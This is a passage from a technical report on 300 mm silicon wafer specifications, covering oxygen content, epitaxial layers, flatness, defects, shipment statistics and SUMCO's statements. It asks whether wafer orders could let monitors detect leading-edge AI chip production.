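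| Wafers | Published oxygen content | On the early-1980s ASTM scale |
|---|---|---|
| Typical Czochralski crystal (Válek and Šik) | 6 to 11 × 10¹⁷ per cm³ | About 9 to 17 ppma |
| Range in use in 2000 (Huff) | 18 to 31 ppma, scale not stated | Perhaps 9 to 16 ppma |
| General chip production, undated (Semiconductor Digest) | 24 to 33 ppma, scale not stated | Perhaps 12 to 17 ppma |
| Low-oxygen wafers for radio chips (SEH) | Under 6.4 ppma | Under 6.4 ppma |
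| Float-zone reference wafer (Válek and Šik) | Under 10¹⁶ per cm³ | Under 0.2 ppma |

Many power devices also use silicon with little or no oxygen, but float-zone crystals reach only 200 mm in diameter. A company making power devices on 300 mm wafers must therefore use Czochralski crystal, probably grown in a magnetic field if it needs low oxygen.

### Whether leading-edge logic has its own oxygen range

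No public source gives an oxygen range that only leading-edge logic uses. The table of wafer targets in the 2007 ITRS has rows for flatness, particles and several other properties, but none for oxygen.

There is also little reason to expect such a range. Oxygen content used to determine how many precipitates a wafer would form, but wafer makers can now control the two separately. Adding nitrogen produces precipitates even when oxygen is low. Válek and Šik describe another method, which heats the wafer to about 1200°C for some tens of seconds and then cools it quickly. This leaves vacancies deep in the wafer but few near the surface. Precipitates later form only where there are vacancies, and the result hardly depends on the oxygen content.

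Newer factories need these methods more because they use lower temperatures and shorter heating steps. ITRS warned in 2011 that such processes no longer produced many precipitates by themselves, and advised chipmakers that relied on gettering to discuss the options with their supplier. Of three companies making the same kind of processor, one might choose more oxygen, another might add nitrogen, and a third might rely on a heavily doped wafer under an epitaxial layer, which traps metals in a different way.

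A monitor may learn more from an oxygen limit about a particular factory than about its product. Huff considered a tolerance of ±2 ppma sufficient, so a buyer may pick a fairly narrow target to suit its own heating steps. A company that secretly copied a declared process at a second site might well order wafers with the same target. But many unrelated factories could share that target by chance, so a match would be weak evidence.

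Very low oxygen is more informative, because it suggests power or radio chips and would give a monitor some reason to look elsewhere first. An inspector could measure the oxygen content of an unused wafer with infrared light, but only if the silicon is lightly doped. Heavily doped silicon, including the wafers under some epitaxial layers, blocks the light.

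## Epitaxial layers in logic and other chips

A wafer maker can grow a thin layer of new silicon on a polished wafer to cover its pits and oxygen particles. Logic makers usually pay for this epitaxial layer and memory makers usually don't, so it is one of the few items on a wafer order that tends to differ by chip type. There are many exceptions, some involving very large numbers of wafers.

### How the layer grows

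The wafer maker puts a polished wafer in a reactor and heats it in hydrogen, which strips the thin natural oxide from its surface. It then adds a gas that contains silicon. NPTEL's *Fabrication of CMOS Integrated Circuits*, an Indian online course, lists four such gases: silicon tetrachloride, trichlorosilane, dichlorosilane and silane. Wafer makers commonly use trichlorosilane, which reacts with the hydrogen:

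SiHCl₃ + H₂ → Si + 3HCl

The silicon atoms settle on the hot surface and extend the crystal lattice below. At about 1100 to 1150°C, the layer grows by a few micrometres a minute, so a 3 µm layer takes a minute or two. Silane works at lower temperatures, but it also breaks down in the gas above the wafer and can leave dust on the surface. A trace of a dopant gas sets the layer's resistivity.

Reactors that process one wafer at a time produce more even layers than those that process a batch. For its best grade of power-device wafer, GlobalWafers quotes a thickness variation of ±4% from batch reactors and ±2% from single-wafer ones. Okmetic's product page *300 mm Epitaxial (EPI) silicon wafers* lists a variation of less than 0.5% for wafers meant for logic.

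After growth, the supplier checks the layer's thickness, resistivity and surface. The usual thickness test shines infrared light on the wafer. Some of the light reflects from the surface and some from the boundary where the doping changes, and the way the two reflections combine shows how thick the layer is. The M62 standard (SEMI, 2017) lists this test for lightly doped layers on heavily doped wafers. If the layer and wafer have similar doping, the boundary barely reflects, so an inspector with an infrared instrument might mistake an epitaxial wafer for a polished one. A laboratory could still identify the epitaxial wafer by measuring oxygen at different depths, because the layer contains much less oxygen than the wafer beneath it, but that test damages the wafer.

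The supplier scans the surface for defects with a laser, as for polished wafers. The epitaxial layer has no COPs, but it can have other defects. A speck of dirt on the original wafer may cause a large bump or a stacking fault, where planes of atoms lie in the wrong order. M62 limits how many of these defects a wafer may have.

### Reading p/p+ and p/p−

Doping silicon with boron leaves it short of electrons and makes it p-type, while doping it with phosphorus, arsenic or antimony supplies extra electrons and makes it n-type. Suppliers describe an epitaxial wafer by writing the layer's type first, then that of the substrate, the wafer under the layer. A plus sign means heavy doping and a minus sign means light doping, so p/p+ is an ordinary p-type layer on a heavily doped p-type substrate. In p/p−, both the layer and the substrate are lightly doped.

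The symbols p− and p+ have no exact limits, but they indicate very different doping levels. A p− substrate might have a resistivity of 10 ohm-cm, or about one boron atom per 37 million silicon atoms. A p+ substrate at 0.01 ohm-cm has about one per 6,000.

| Structure | Layer | Substrate resistivity | Uses that suppliers list |
|---|---|---|---|
| p/p− | Usually a few micrometres or less | Roughly 1 to 100 ohm-cm | Logic, microcontrollers, NOR flash, power management chips |
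| p/p+ | 3 to 7 µm in NPTEL's example | Roughly 0.01 to 0.02 ohm-cm | Processors, image sensors, HBM |
| n/n++ | From about 3 µm to 120 µm | Down to below 0.001 ohm-cm | Power transistors |

GlobalWafers offers epitaxial layers with resistivities of 0.8 to 60 ohm-cm when both the layer and the substrate are doped with boron. No chipmaker appears to have published the epitaxial layer thickness or resistivity it orders for processes at 7 nm or below.

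### What each structure gives the chipmaker

Both p-type structures provide a surface without voids, because the top layer is grown from gas and doesn't cool from a melt as the crystal does. In tests on p/p− wafers, a layer 0.3 to 1 µm thick was enough to cover the pits and improve the insulation under transistor gates. A p/p+ layer usually has to be thicker, because boron from the substrate spreads upward whenever the factory heats the wafer.

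A p+ substrate also protects against latch-up, a short circuit that can form inside a chip. Most logic uses CMOS, which places n-type and p-type transistors side by side. Their neighbouring regions form two unwanted transistors that feed current to each other. If a stray current raises the voltage in the substrate by about 0.7 V, one of them turns on and switches on the second, which then keeps the first on. Current flows straight from the power supply to ground until someone cuts the power or the chip burns out.

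The voltage equals the stray current times the resistance of its path. As an illustration, a current of 5 mA through 200 ohms produces 1 V, which is enough to start latch-up, but through 10 ohms it produces only 0.05 V. A heavily doped substrate provides the low-resistance path. The patent *Method for forming epitaxial semiconductor wafer for CMOS integrated circuits* gives this as the reason for putting the lightly doped layer, which the transistors need, on a heavily doped substrate.

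Newer chips depend less on this protection. In 2011, ITRS suggested that it might no longer be critical, because trenches between transistors and different doping methods also suppress latch-up. Supply voltages have also fallen to around 0.7 V in the cores of the newest processors, and latch-up generally needs about 1 V or more to sustain itself. The circuits that connect a chip to other components use higher voltages and still need some protection.

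The two structures also trap metals differently. In p/p+ wafers, boron holds iron and copper in the substrate. A p− substrate relies on oxygen precipitates, and epitaxy can remove the seeds from which they grow. SEH says ordinary p/p− wafers therefore trap metals poorly and are weaker. It adds nitrogen to fix this, as it does for its annealed wafers. SEH describes the nitrogen-doped wafers as suited to low-temperature advanced CMOS and used worldwide for leading-edge processes, but its text is undated and probably more than a decade old.

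Leading-edge logic today therefore probably uses p/p− more than p/p+. Consistent with this, Okmetic recommends p/p− for logic and p/p+ mainly for sensors, but GlobalWafers lists p/p+ and even p/p++ for processors. A monitor could not treat either structure as proof of a particular process, and Okmetic also recommends p/p− for microcontrollers.

### What growth does to flatness

Any variation in the layer's thickness adds to the unevenness of the wafer. A 2% variation in a 3 µm layer is 60 nm, as much as some flatness limits allow for an entire site, while a 0.5% variation is 15 nm. Much of the variation is gradual, so the scanner can correct part of it by tilting the wafer, but a logic maker still has a good reason to order a thin layer.

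The rim is harder to control because its surfaces have different crystal orientations, and silicon grows on them at different speeds. On a standard wafer, the pattern repeats every quarter turn, leaving some parts of the rim higher than others. Gas flow and temperature also change near the edge. In the patent on using an oxide coating to prevent growth on the rim, the coated wafer had about a third of the edge flatness error of the uncoated one, so uneven growth can affect edge flatness more than polishing does.

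Power devices can tolerate much more variation in thickness because their features are far larger. Okmetic allows up to 3% in its thick layers, which is 3 µm on a layer of 100 µm. An immersion scanner could not keep such a surface in focus if much of that variation fell within one exposure.

### Why logic and memory makers choose differently

SEMI's review of 2025 linked AI demand to epitaxial wafers for logic and polished wafers for HBM. In a forecast the previous October, SEMI (2025) said more specifically that the epitaxial wafers were for "leading edge logic devices".

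The wafer supplier SUMCO divided its market the same way in a 2023 call with investors. According to Alpha Spread's transcript, *Mixed Q3 Results, Weak Market, Hopeful Tech Advances*, SUMCO charted its customers' inventories as epitaxial wafers for logic and polished wafers for memory. Demand for the epitaxial wafers was falling gradually, while demand for the polished wafers had dropped sharply. This division suggests that most logic makers buy epitaxial wafers, but SUMCO's logic category includes legacy chips as well as leading-edge ones.

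Cost seems to be the main reason for the split. ITRS described DRAM as a commodity that manufacturers commonly make on cheaper polished wafers. Makers of high-performance logic accepted the higher price of epitaxial wafers for protection against latch-up and soft errors, in which a stray particle of radiation flips a bit. ITRS also advised chipmakers to compare the total cost of each working die instead of the price of the wafer.

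Suppose an epitaxial layer adds $30 to the price of a wafer. The layer pays for itself if it saves 0.2% of the dies on a finished wafer worth $15,000, or 1% on one worth $3,000. These prices are invented, but a wafer of leading-edge processors is generally worth much more than a wafer of ordinary memory.

Memory makers can also deal with defects by replacing faulty cells with spare rows and columns built into each DRAM or NAND chip. Most logic circuits have no such spares. In modern NAND, the memory cells sit in a stack of films above the wafer, so a pit in the silicon harms them less than it would harm a transistor built in the surface.

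Polished wafers have improved too, as COP-free crystal gives memory makers much of the benefit of an epitaxial surface. GlobalWafers recommends it for flash on the grounds that it costs less. However, ITRS mentioned data suggesting that DRAM on polished wafers may suffer from very shallow scratches and pits, which seem to be rarer on epitaxial wafers.

HBM may be a partial exception, since Okmetic lists it as a use for p/p+ wafers. Okmetic doesn't explain why on its page, but thinning is a plausible reason. Memory makers grind HBM dies down to a few tens of micrometres, and GlobalWafers warns that grinding the back of a wafer can introduce metals and suggests p/p+ as one solution. If a polished wafer has no precipitates in its top 20 µm and the factory thins it to 30 µm, only 10 µm of metal-trapping silicon remains. A p/p+ wafer with a 5 µm epitaxial layer would keep 25 µm.

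Okmetic may also be referring to the base die under the stack, which is a logic chip. Okmetic gives no sales figures, whereas SEMI's statements come from an industry group that collects shipment data, so most HBM probably still starts on polished wafers. But a monitor who assumed that every epitaxial wafer was for logic could miss some HBM production.

### Epitaxial wafers outside leading-edge logic

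Shipment figures suggest that a large share of epitaxial wafers goes to chips other than leading-edge logic. SEMI (2025) reported that wafer shipments fell 0.4% from the previous quarter in the third quarter of 2025, and that the recovery was soft "particularly for epitaxial wafers". Yet it named advanced logic among the main reasons for growth over the year so far. If leading-edge logic dominated epitaxial demand, epitaxial wafers would probably be doing better than the rest. This is weak evidence because it covers only one quarter, and customers can shift deliveries by a few weeks.

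SUMCO's account of the same period offers an explanation. Alpha Spread's *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025) quotes SUMCO's chairman, Mayuki Hashimoto, as saying that wafers for 7 nm or 5 nm and below were selling "like hot cakes" while customers still held large stocks of wafers for 28 and 40 nm logic. SUMCO had earlier charted logic wafers as epitaxial, so many of the wafers in those stocks were probably epitaxial too. According to Alpha Spread's summary of the call, wafers for leading-edge logic and HBM together made up only about 20% of SUMCO's 300 mm revenue.

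Hashimoto also said that producing wafers for 28 or 40 nm chips differs greatly from producing leading-edge ones. This is useful evidence that suppliers make a distinct leading-edge grade. In SEMI's review of 2025, Ginji Yada, another SUMCO executive, said that the move to processes below 3 nm was raising requirements for wafer quality and consistency. Neither named the properties that differ, and both work for a company that profits from selling better wafers. The word "epitaxial" on an order would not distinguish the two grades, because both can have an epitaxial layer.

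Image sensors are another major use. According to SEH, manufacturers most commonly make them on epitaxial wafers, partly because a crystal defect can ruin a pixel. Okmetic offers p/p+, n/p+ and multi-layer wafers for image sensors and for sensors that measure distance with light.

Power devices are easier to recognise. The epitaxial layer has to withstand the full voltage when the device is off, and silicon can hold off very roughly 10 V per micrometre, so a 600 V device needs a layer around 50 or 60 µm thick. When the device is on, current flows down through the layer and the substrate, so the substrate is doped extremely heavily to minimise its resistance. Okmetic offers power-device layers up to 120 µm thick, some with resistivities as high as 500 ohm-cm.

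No logic process needs a 50 µm layer, so a monitor could safely exclude such orders. M62 has separate specifications for layers thicker than 25 µm, used in discrete power devices, and for thinner layers, used in integrated circuits. Thickness alone can't identify every power-device wafer, because GlobalWafers sells power-device layers as thin as 3 µm. A very heavily doped n-type substrate would usually identify those. The monitor would therefore need the full layer description, which is part of the order form but may not appear on an invoice.

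Evertiq quotes SUMCO's Masatsugu Miura as saying in 2026 that AI-related demand had spread to power devices and photonics (chips that handle light). A rise in a country's epitaxial orders could therefore reflect demand for power supplies for data centres that use imported accelerators.

### Leading-edge logic without a bought layer

No public source identifies a chipmaker that mass-produces logic at 7 nm or below on polished or annealed wafers, but there is some evidence that it would be possible. GlobalWafers says chipmakers use its argon-annealed wafers in advanced CMOS processes and advertises their "epi-like performance at lower cost". The wafers' COP-free zone is at least 10 µm deep, far deeper than any transistor reaches.

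ITRS reported in 2011 that many leading-edge devices already used annealed wafers. However, "leading-edge" then meant roughly 32 nm, and SEH's description of its annealed wafers refers to processes below 180 nm. Suppliers also have an interest in presenting each product in their catalogues as suitable for as many customers as possible. These sources show that logic makers have used other surfaces, but not that anyone does so at 7 nm.

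Silicon-on-insulator (SOI) wafers are another exception. They have a thin film of silicon on a buried oxide layer, which blocks the current path required for latch-up. Some makers of high-performance processors adopted them, and IBM used them down to the 14 nm generation, but the main processes at 7 nm and below do not use them. An accelerator producer that wanted to use SOI would have to redesign its transistors, and its wafer order would stand out because SOI wafers are much rarer than epitaxial ones.

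A producer could also buy polished wafers and grow the layer itself, which would remove the word "epitaxial" from the order altogether.

### The layers a chip factory grows itself

Chip factories already grow thin crystalline layers themselves while building transistors. The clearest sign of the newest processes is a stack of alternating silicon and silicon-germanium layers, which chipmakers need for gate-all-around transistors.

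A transistor's gate switches the current in a strip of silicon called the channel. In the fin transistors used at 7 nm, the channel is an upright ridge, and the gate covers three sides of it. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is several thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each one, which gives it better control of the current and reduces leakage when the transistor is off.

To make the sheets, the factory first removes all oxide from the wafer. It then grows alternating layers of silicon-germanium and silicon, typically three or four of each, and etches the stack into narrow ridges. After building the ends of the transistors, which hold the sheets in place, it dissolves the silicon-germanium with a chemical that barely affects silicon. This leaves the silicon sheets suspended, and the factory fills the space around them with insulation and metal to form the gate.

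Silicon-germanium suits this job because its lattice is close enough to silicon's for one to grow on the other as a single crystal. Germanium's lattice is about 4% larger than silicon's, so a layer with 30% germanium would naturally be a little over 1% too large, and the silicon below compresses it to fit. If the layer gets too thick or too hot, dislocations can form and relieve the strain. Heat also blurs the boundaries between layers. Factories therefore grow the stack several hundred degrees below the temperature used for the epitaxial layer on a bought wafer.

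The stack is also much thinner. Three pairs of layers, each layer about 10 nm thick, total about 60 nm, or one-fiftieth of a 3 µm epitaxial layer. An order for an "epitaxial wafer" almost always refers to the thick silicon layer underneath. M62 applies only to silicon grown on silicon, so it provides no standard way to order the stack. A wafer supplier could in principle deliver wafers with the stack on them, but chipmakers treat its exact thicknesses and composition as part of their own process.

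Finding the stack inside a factory would be strong evidence of leading-edge logic production, because Samsung's 3 nm, TSMC's 2 nm and Intel's 18A processes all need it and legacy logic has no use for it. An inspector could find it by examining a partly finished wafer with X-rays or cutting a slice for an electron microscope. Purchases of germanium gas would be much weaker evidence, because factories have long used single regions of silicon-germanium at the ends of ordinary transistors to speed up the current. Memory makers have also been studying similar stacks for future DRAM.

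A factory could still be making accelerators even if no stack is found, because SMIC's 7 nm process and the TSMC 3 nm generation used for NVIDIA's Rubin are both based on fins, which do not need one.

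## How well the specifications separate logic, memory and legacy chips

A complete wafer order lists the diameter, flatness, oxygen content and epitaxial layer, and these specifications combined may match fewer types of chip than any one of them alone. With public information, a monitor could distinguish wafers for leading-edge logic from 200 mm wafers and from those used for most memory and most power devices. Distinguishing them from 300 mm wafers for older logic is much harder, although wafer makers treat the two as different products.

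### Comparing the specifications

The first row of the table compares leading-edge logic with all the other groups, and each row below compares it with one group. "Distinct" means the wafers usually differ in that property, and "overlapping" means they are often much the same. "Not public" means published sources give too little information to tell.

| Chips | Diameter | Flatness | Nanotopography | Defects | Oxygen | Epitaxial layer |
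|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | Overlapping | Overlapping | Not public | Not public | Not public | Overlapping |
| HBM and other DRAM | Overlapping | Overlapping | Not public | Not public | Not public | Distinct (usually none) |
| NAND | Overlapping | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Distinct (usually none) |
| Mature 300 mm logic | Overlapping | Overlapping | Not public | Not public | Not public | Overlapping |
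| Image sensors and power chips | Overlapping | Sensors not public; power distinct (looser) | Not public | Not public | Sensors not public; power often distinct (very low) | Sensors overlapping; power distinct (often thick) |
| 200 mm chips | Distinct | Distinct (usually looser) | Distinct (usually rougher) | Not public | Not public | Overlapping |

About half the entries are "not public". An inspector with access to contracts could fill them in, but some would probably overlap between chip types. For example, a maker of large camera sensors has as much reason to want clean wafers as a maker of accelerators.

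Diameter and a full description of the epitaxial layer together separate the chip types best. A monitor would first set aside every order for 200 mm wafers. Among the 300 mm orders, most of those for polished wafers come from memory makers, and those for epitaxial layers tens of micrometres thick come from makers of power devices. The remaining orders are for 300 mm wafers with an epitaxial layer of a few micrometres or less, which mostly go to makers of leading-edge logic, mature logic and image sensors.

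The most serious remaining confusion is between leading-edge and mature logic, such as 28 nm car controllers.

The combination also can't separate AI processors from phone and PC processors. SUMCO's investor slides, *2025年12月期第2四半期決算説明会* (2025), forecast demand for wafers for the most advanced logic. They divide that demand into data centres and PCs, smartphones, and a mixed group that includes consumer, industrial and automotive chips. SUMCO thus treats the wafers for all these uses as one category.

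Wafer specifications make it hard to tell HBM from ordinary DRAM, or DRAM from NAND. Hashimoto, SUMCO's chairman, told investors in February 2026 that memory makers had shifted capacity from ordinary DRAM to HBM and from NAND to DRAM, according to a transcript from Stock Alarm, a stock-data service. These shifts suggest that the wafers are similar, though a factory could order different wafers when it converts a line.

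A little evidence suggests that HBM wafers are different. In Alpha Spread's transcript of SUMCO's November 2025 call, Hashimoto said customers had already certified SUMCO for HBM and called this very important. Memory makers therefore seem to check suppliers specifically for HBM, but they could do so without changing any limit on the order form.

Wafers for bonded NAND may overlap with those for leading-edge logic in flatness or nanotopography. Hashimoto said that bonded NAND needs relatively advanced wafers and that Chinese companies could not easily make it. In the same transcript, however, Hashimoto said that China's YMTC had used bonding from the outset and bought nearly all its wafers from Chinese suppliers. Either the wafers are less advanced than Hashimoto suggested, or Chinese wafer makers are more capable.

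### SUMCO's evidence for a separate grade

Hashimoto's remarks in November 2025 are the strongest public evidence that leading-edge wafers are a distinct product. Hashimoto said that wafers for 28 or 40 nm chips are very different from leading-edge ones in how difficult they are to make. Hashimoto also said that SUMCO could not make wafers for AI logic on its existing equipment and would have to modernise plants that had been supplying wafers for 14 and 28 nm chips.

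Hashimoto said that even SUMCO's new lines at a foreign joint venture needed modernising. SUMCO had spent about ¥100 billion on copying its existing lines at the venture, where there was little leading-edge demand.

SUMCO has an interest in saying this. It had an operating loss of ¥1.6 billion that quarter, and an analyst on the call put its capital spending since 2019 at about ¥880 billion. Hashimoto was explaining to investors why that spending had been necessary and why Chinese competitors did not yet threaten SUMCO in the most profitable part of the market.

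However, SUMCO is also paying to convert its older lines. METI's *供給確保計画の概要* (2026), a summary from Japan's industry ministry, describes a ¥58 billion SUMCO plan to mass-produce "high-precision" 300 mm wafers on those lines. The ministry will pay up to ¥19.3 billion. The plan covers crystal growth for about 116,000 wafers a month and wafer processing for 219,000, with production starting between January 2028 and March 2031.

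If the grades differed only in flatness, SUMCO probably wouldn't need to convert its crystal furnaces. Its plan to convert both stages therefore suggests that crystal defects or oxygen also matter, though SUMCO may simply need more crystal of the right kind. The ministry's summary doesn't define "high-precision" or mention AI, and the subsidy gives SUMCO another reason to describe the wafers as special.

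SUMCO's *有価証券報告書* (2026), its annual filing with Japanese regulators, similarly reports that SUMCO is upgrading existing plants to meet leading-edge demand, while customers plan to cut wafer purchases for other kinds of logic. The filing is stronger evidence than a remark on a call because a company can be penalized for false statements in it. But its discussion of business conditions gives no technical reason for the upgrades.

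The behaviour of SUMCO's customers is perhaps better evidence than the company's own statements that leading-edge and older logic wafers are not interchangeable. By late 2025, customers had bought so many unneeded wafers under long-term contracts that they were renting warehouses to store them. The surplus was mainly of wafers for 16, 28 and 40 nm logic. Yet in February 2026 Hashimoto said leading-edge wafers were in short supply. If the wafers were interchangeable, a chipmaker with both kinds of factory could have used its surplus on its newest lines.

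This argument has gaps. The information about the stocks comes from SUMCO, and the chipmakers with the largest surpluses may not be those that need leading-edge wafers. The argument also shows only that chipmakers prefer the better wafer for their newest processes, not that they need it.

### What other wafer makers have said

None of the other large wafer makers appears to have said publicly that its older equipment cannot make wafers for AI logic. Their recent statements are mostly about demand. TechNews' *矽晶圓出貨強勁 信越化學「電子材料」獲利創新高* (2026) reports that strong wafer shipments helped Japan's Shin-Etsu, the largest wafer maker, earn a record profit in its electronic materials business. Chen's *GlobalWafers says AI demand is lifting utilization* (2026) reports that the company's factories were busy and that it had begun talks on new long-term contracts.

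The Korean wafer maker SK Siltron has started production at a KRW 2.3 trillion extension of its plant in Gumi. Wang (2026), in *SK Siltron begins 300mm wafer production at KRW2.3 trillion Gumi plant*, describes the output as 300 mm wafers for advanced memory chips. This fits the usual division between logic and memory wafers, but does not show whether SK Siltron could also make logic wafers on the same lines.

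Siltronic's patents fit Hashimoto's claim better, because their method for making very flat edges needs an extra machine after ordinary polishing. If leading-edge customers ask for edges that flat, an older plant without such a machine could not supply those customers. Siltronic does not say in the patents whether any customer asks for this.

In February 2026 Hashimoto also said that only two companies were "doing leading edge". It is unclear whether Hashimoto meant wafer makers or chipmakers. If wafer makers, the second company would presumably be Shin-Etsu, and a monitor would have very few suppliers to watch. But that reading is hard to reconcile with GlobalWafers' marketing of wafers for logic with very small features. Hashimoto's earlier claim, in November, that some suppliers could make only wafers for mature processes is easier to believe.

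### How many wafers each group uses

SUMCO's market estimates are rough but unusually detailed for a public source. The table gives worldwide figures for 300 mm wafers from the calls in November 2025 and February 2026.

| Use | Wafers a month | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Logic at 5 nm and below | About 500,000 | November 2025 |
| HBM | 200,000 to 250,000 | November 2025 |
| All DRAM for AI | 500,000 to 600,000 | February 2026 |
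| All DRAM for AI, three to four years later | 1.5 million | February 2026 |
| NAND for AI servers | Around 200,000 | February 2026 |
| All 300 mm wafers in 2028 | Nearly 10 million | November 2025 |

Hashimoto put the total for leading-edge logic and HBM at 600,000 to 700,000 wafers a month, but the separate figures add up to 700,000 to 750,000. When an analyst asked what the total covered, Hashimoto agreed that "leading edge" meant 7 nm or lower, but it remained unclear whether the total included 7 nm logic. An error of 100,000 wafers a month would matter little to an investor, but it would far exceed the output of many chip factories.

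The February estimate for DRAM is more than twice the November estimate for HBM because it covers more kinds of memory. An AI server has HBM beside its accelerators and ordinary DRAM for its central processors. On these figures, roughly 250,000 to 400,000 wafers a month would be for ordinary DRAM. This range is approximate because HBM production was growing in the three months between the estimates.

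So even wafers that SUMCO labels as AI-related are often used for chips outside the accelerator package. A monitor who used the larger number to estimate HBM production could overstate it by a factor of two or three.

Forecasts for AI memory have also changed quickly. In November, an analyst asked Hashimoto about OpenAI's talk of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month under its partnerships with Samsung and SK hynix. Hashimoto did not dismiss the figure but said he had thought it "quite a large number". Three months later, SUMCO forecast 1.5 million a month for AI within a few years.

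SUMCO's slides from August 2025 are firmer evidence than the spoken estimates, but less detailed. SUMCO forecast in them that demand for wafers for the most advanced logic would grow by 16% a year between 2024 and 2028, which amounts to about 81% over the four years.

Later statements from 2026 do not appear to update the volumes for each grade. Quartr's *Sumco (3436) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports that AI demand raised SUMCO's 300 mm shipments to a record and that the company expected to use its full capacity in the fourth quarter. Neither statement gives the number of wafers for leading-edge logic.

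A monitor who could see the grade of every wafer would have far fewer factories to check. The 500,000 wafers a month for logic at 5 nm and below would fill only three or four factories of the size Hashimoto mentioned, 150,000 wafers a month each. Any other factory that began ordering the same grade would stand out. A factory buying wafers for 7 nm chips would be harder to spot, because nobody has published a separate count of those wafers.

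### Why shipment statistics don't show grades

SEMI publishes worldwide wafer shipments in square inches, so that wafers of different diameters can be combined into one measure of the silicon surface available to chipmakers. The total doesn't show which diameters were shipped or what the wafers are for. A million square inches could be about 9,100 wafers of 300 mm or 20,500 wafers of 200 mm, and silicon for car controllers is counted the same way as silicon for AI accelerators.

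The table shows recent totals. The figure for 2025 comes from SEMI, the figures for the first half of 2026 come from SEMI (2026), and the figure for the third quarter of 2026 comes from Evertiq. SEMI had earlier reported the third quarter of 2025.

| Period | Million square inches |
|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 12,973 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 3,313 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 3,275 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 3,573 |
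| Third quarter of 2026 | 3,756 |

SUMCO estimates the whole market for logic at 5 nm and below at 500,000 wafers a month. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 110 square inches, so this comes to roughly 164 million square inches a quarter, or about 5% of total shipments in the third quarter of 2025. Shipments grew by more than that between the first and second quarters of 2026, rising by 298 million square inches, which equals about 900,000 extra 300 mm wafers a month.

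A secret factory would be far too small to see in these totals. One that used 10,000 wafers a month would add about 3.3 million square inches a quarter, less than 0.1% of shipments in the third quarter of 2026.

SEMI says in its press releases which kinds of wafer are in demand, but gives no figures for each kind. Company accounts are not much more helpful. SUMCO, for example, reports its whole business as a single segment, "high-purity silicon", which combines all diameters and grades.

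Data on Chinese wafers are also incomplete. Hashimoto estimated that Chinese companies were making about a million 300 mm wafers a month, including perhaps 200,000 to 300,000 test wafers, but noted that China does not disclose how many it sells or where. The industry data that SUMCO used seemed to include Chinese wafers only some of the time. SUMCO eventually stopped producing its long-term data on wafer demand because the numbers did not match. Monitors without access to suppliers' records would probably be no better at tracking Chinese wafers.

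Private supply contracts may not show the grade either. Hashimoto said in February that SUMCO's long-term contracts set only a total volume, without splitting it between leading-edge and legacy wafers, because nobody knew what the split would be. A monitor would therefore need the individual orders or delivery papers, which come later and are more specific.

### What prices show about grades

No wafer maker appears to publish prices by grade. SEMI reports wafer revenue of $11.4 billion for 2025, which works out to an average of 88 cents per square inch across all diameters and grades. At that average, a 300 mm wafer would cost about $96.

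The average price also fell while leading-edge demand rose. Shipments grew by 5.8% in 2025 but revenue fell by 1.2%, so the average price per square inch dropped by about 7%. SEMI blamed weak demand and prices in traditional applications. An observer who treated a rising average price as a sign of more AI chip production would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Leading-edge wafers cost more than others, and Hashimoto attributed their share of SUMCO's 300 mm revenue, around 20%, to their high prices. How much more they cost is unknown because SUMCO has not published what share of its 300 mm wafers are leading-edge. That share would be 20% if they cost the same as other wafers and about 11% if they cost twice as much.

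The epitaxial layer explains only part of any difference in price. Hashimoto said in February that SUMCO made slightly more profit on each additional epitaxial wafer than on a polished one, and that a shift towards polished wafers had held back profits. An epitaxial wafer could still sell for much more than a polished one, because its price also has to cover the cost of adding the layer.

An unusually high invoice price might therefore indicate a leading-edge grade, but a monitor would need to know what other buyers were paying at the time. In June 2026, *SK Siltron to bring new 300mm wafer capacity online* (Wang, 2026) reported that spare capacity was still holding wafer prices down. By August, GlobalWafers said that tighter supply could raise spot prices later in the year. When supply is tight, a factory that has to buy quickly could pay more than a long-term customer for the same wafer.

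## Whether advanced chips can be made on lower-grade wafers

Chipmakers seem to buy a distinct grade of wafer for their newest processes, but they may not need it. If the better wafer only increases the share of chips that work, a producer willing to accept some extra defective chips could avoid ordering it, and the grade would not be a reliable sign of AI chip production.

The most relevant substitute is the 300 mm wafer sold for 28 nm logic, because many legitimate factories buy it. No chipmaker appears to have published a trial that ran the same 7 nm process on both this wafer and a leading-edge one. Any estimate of the losses from substitution therefore combines documented wafer properties with inference about how they would affect a 7 nm process.

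### Looser flatness

An immersion scanner has the same documented depth of focus for 28 nm and 7 nm chips, though the narrower 7 nm lines tolerate less blur. 7 nm patterns would probably print acceptably over most of a 28 nm-grade wafer, but with less margin for other focus errors.

The first losses would probably come at the wafer's edge. The number of 800 mm² dies on a 300 mm wafer would fall from about 65 to about 60 if the outer 5 mm were too uneven to print, and to about 55 if the outer 10 mm were. Losing the outer 10 mm would remove about 15% of 800 mm² dies and about 14% of 100 mm² dies, so poor edge flatness is not much worse for accelerators than for phone chips.

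How much of the edge a factory would lose depends on its equipment. The illustrative EUV focus budget given earlier allowed 76 nm or 44 nm for wafer unevenness, depending on k₂, and the polished wafers that Hu and colleagues measured were uneven by about 30 to 70 nm near the edge. With the same wafers, one factory could therefore lose almost no edge dies while another loses many.

### More defects

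Defects reduce yield more for large dies. The table applies the roadmap's yield formula, assuming that one defect in five is fatal and that defects fall at random.

| Defects per cm² | Defects per 300 mm wafer | Yield of 1 cm² dies | Yield of 8 cm² dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| 0.1 | 71 | 98.0% | 85.2% |
| 0.5 | 353 | 90.5% | 44.9% |
| 1 | 707 | 81.9% | 20.2% |

With ten times as many wafer defects, a maker of phone-sized dies would lose about 2% of its output, and a maker of accelerator dies about 13%. The formula behind these estimates is documented, but the defect densities of current wafer grades and the fraction of defects that ruin a die at 7 nm are not public.

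The cheapest wafers, which are untreated and have ordinary voids, would be a much bigger problem because they have roughly ten pits per square centimetre, or about 80 on an 8 cm² die. Even if only one pit in a hundred were fatal, 55% of the dies would fail. But wafers for 28 nm logic usually have an epitaxial layer or another low-defect surface, so a producer using them would avoid most of these pits.

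Designers can also make accelerators less sensitive to defects. An accelerator die consists largely of repeated computing units, so they can include a few more than the product needs and switch off the broken ones. If this made defects harmless in half the die's area, the 85.2% yield in the table would rise to about 92%.

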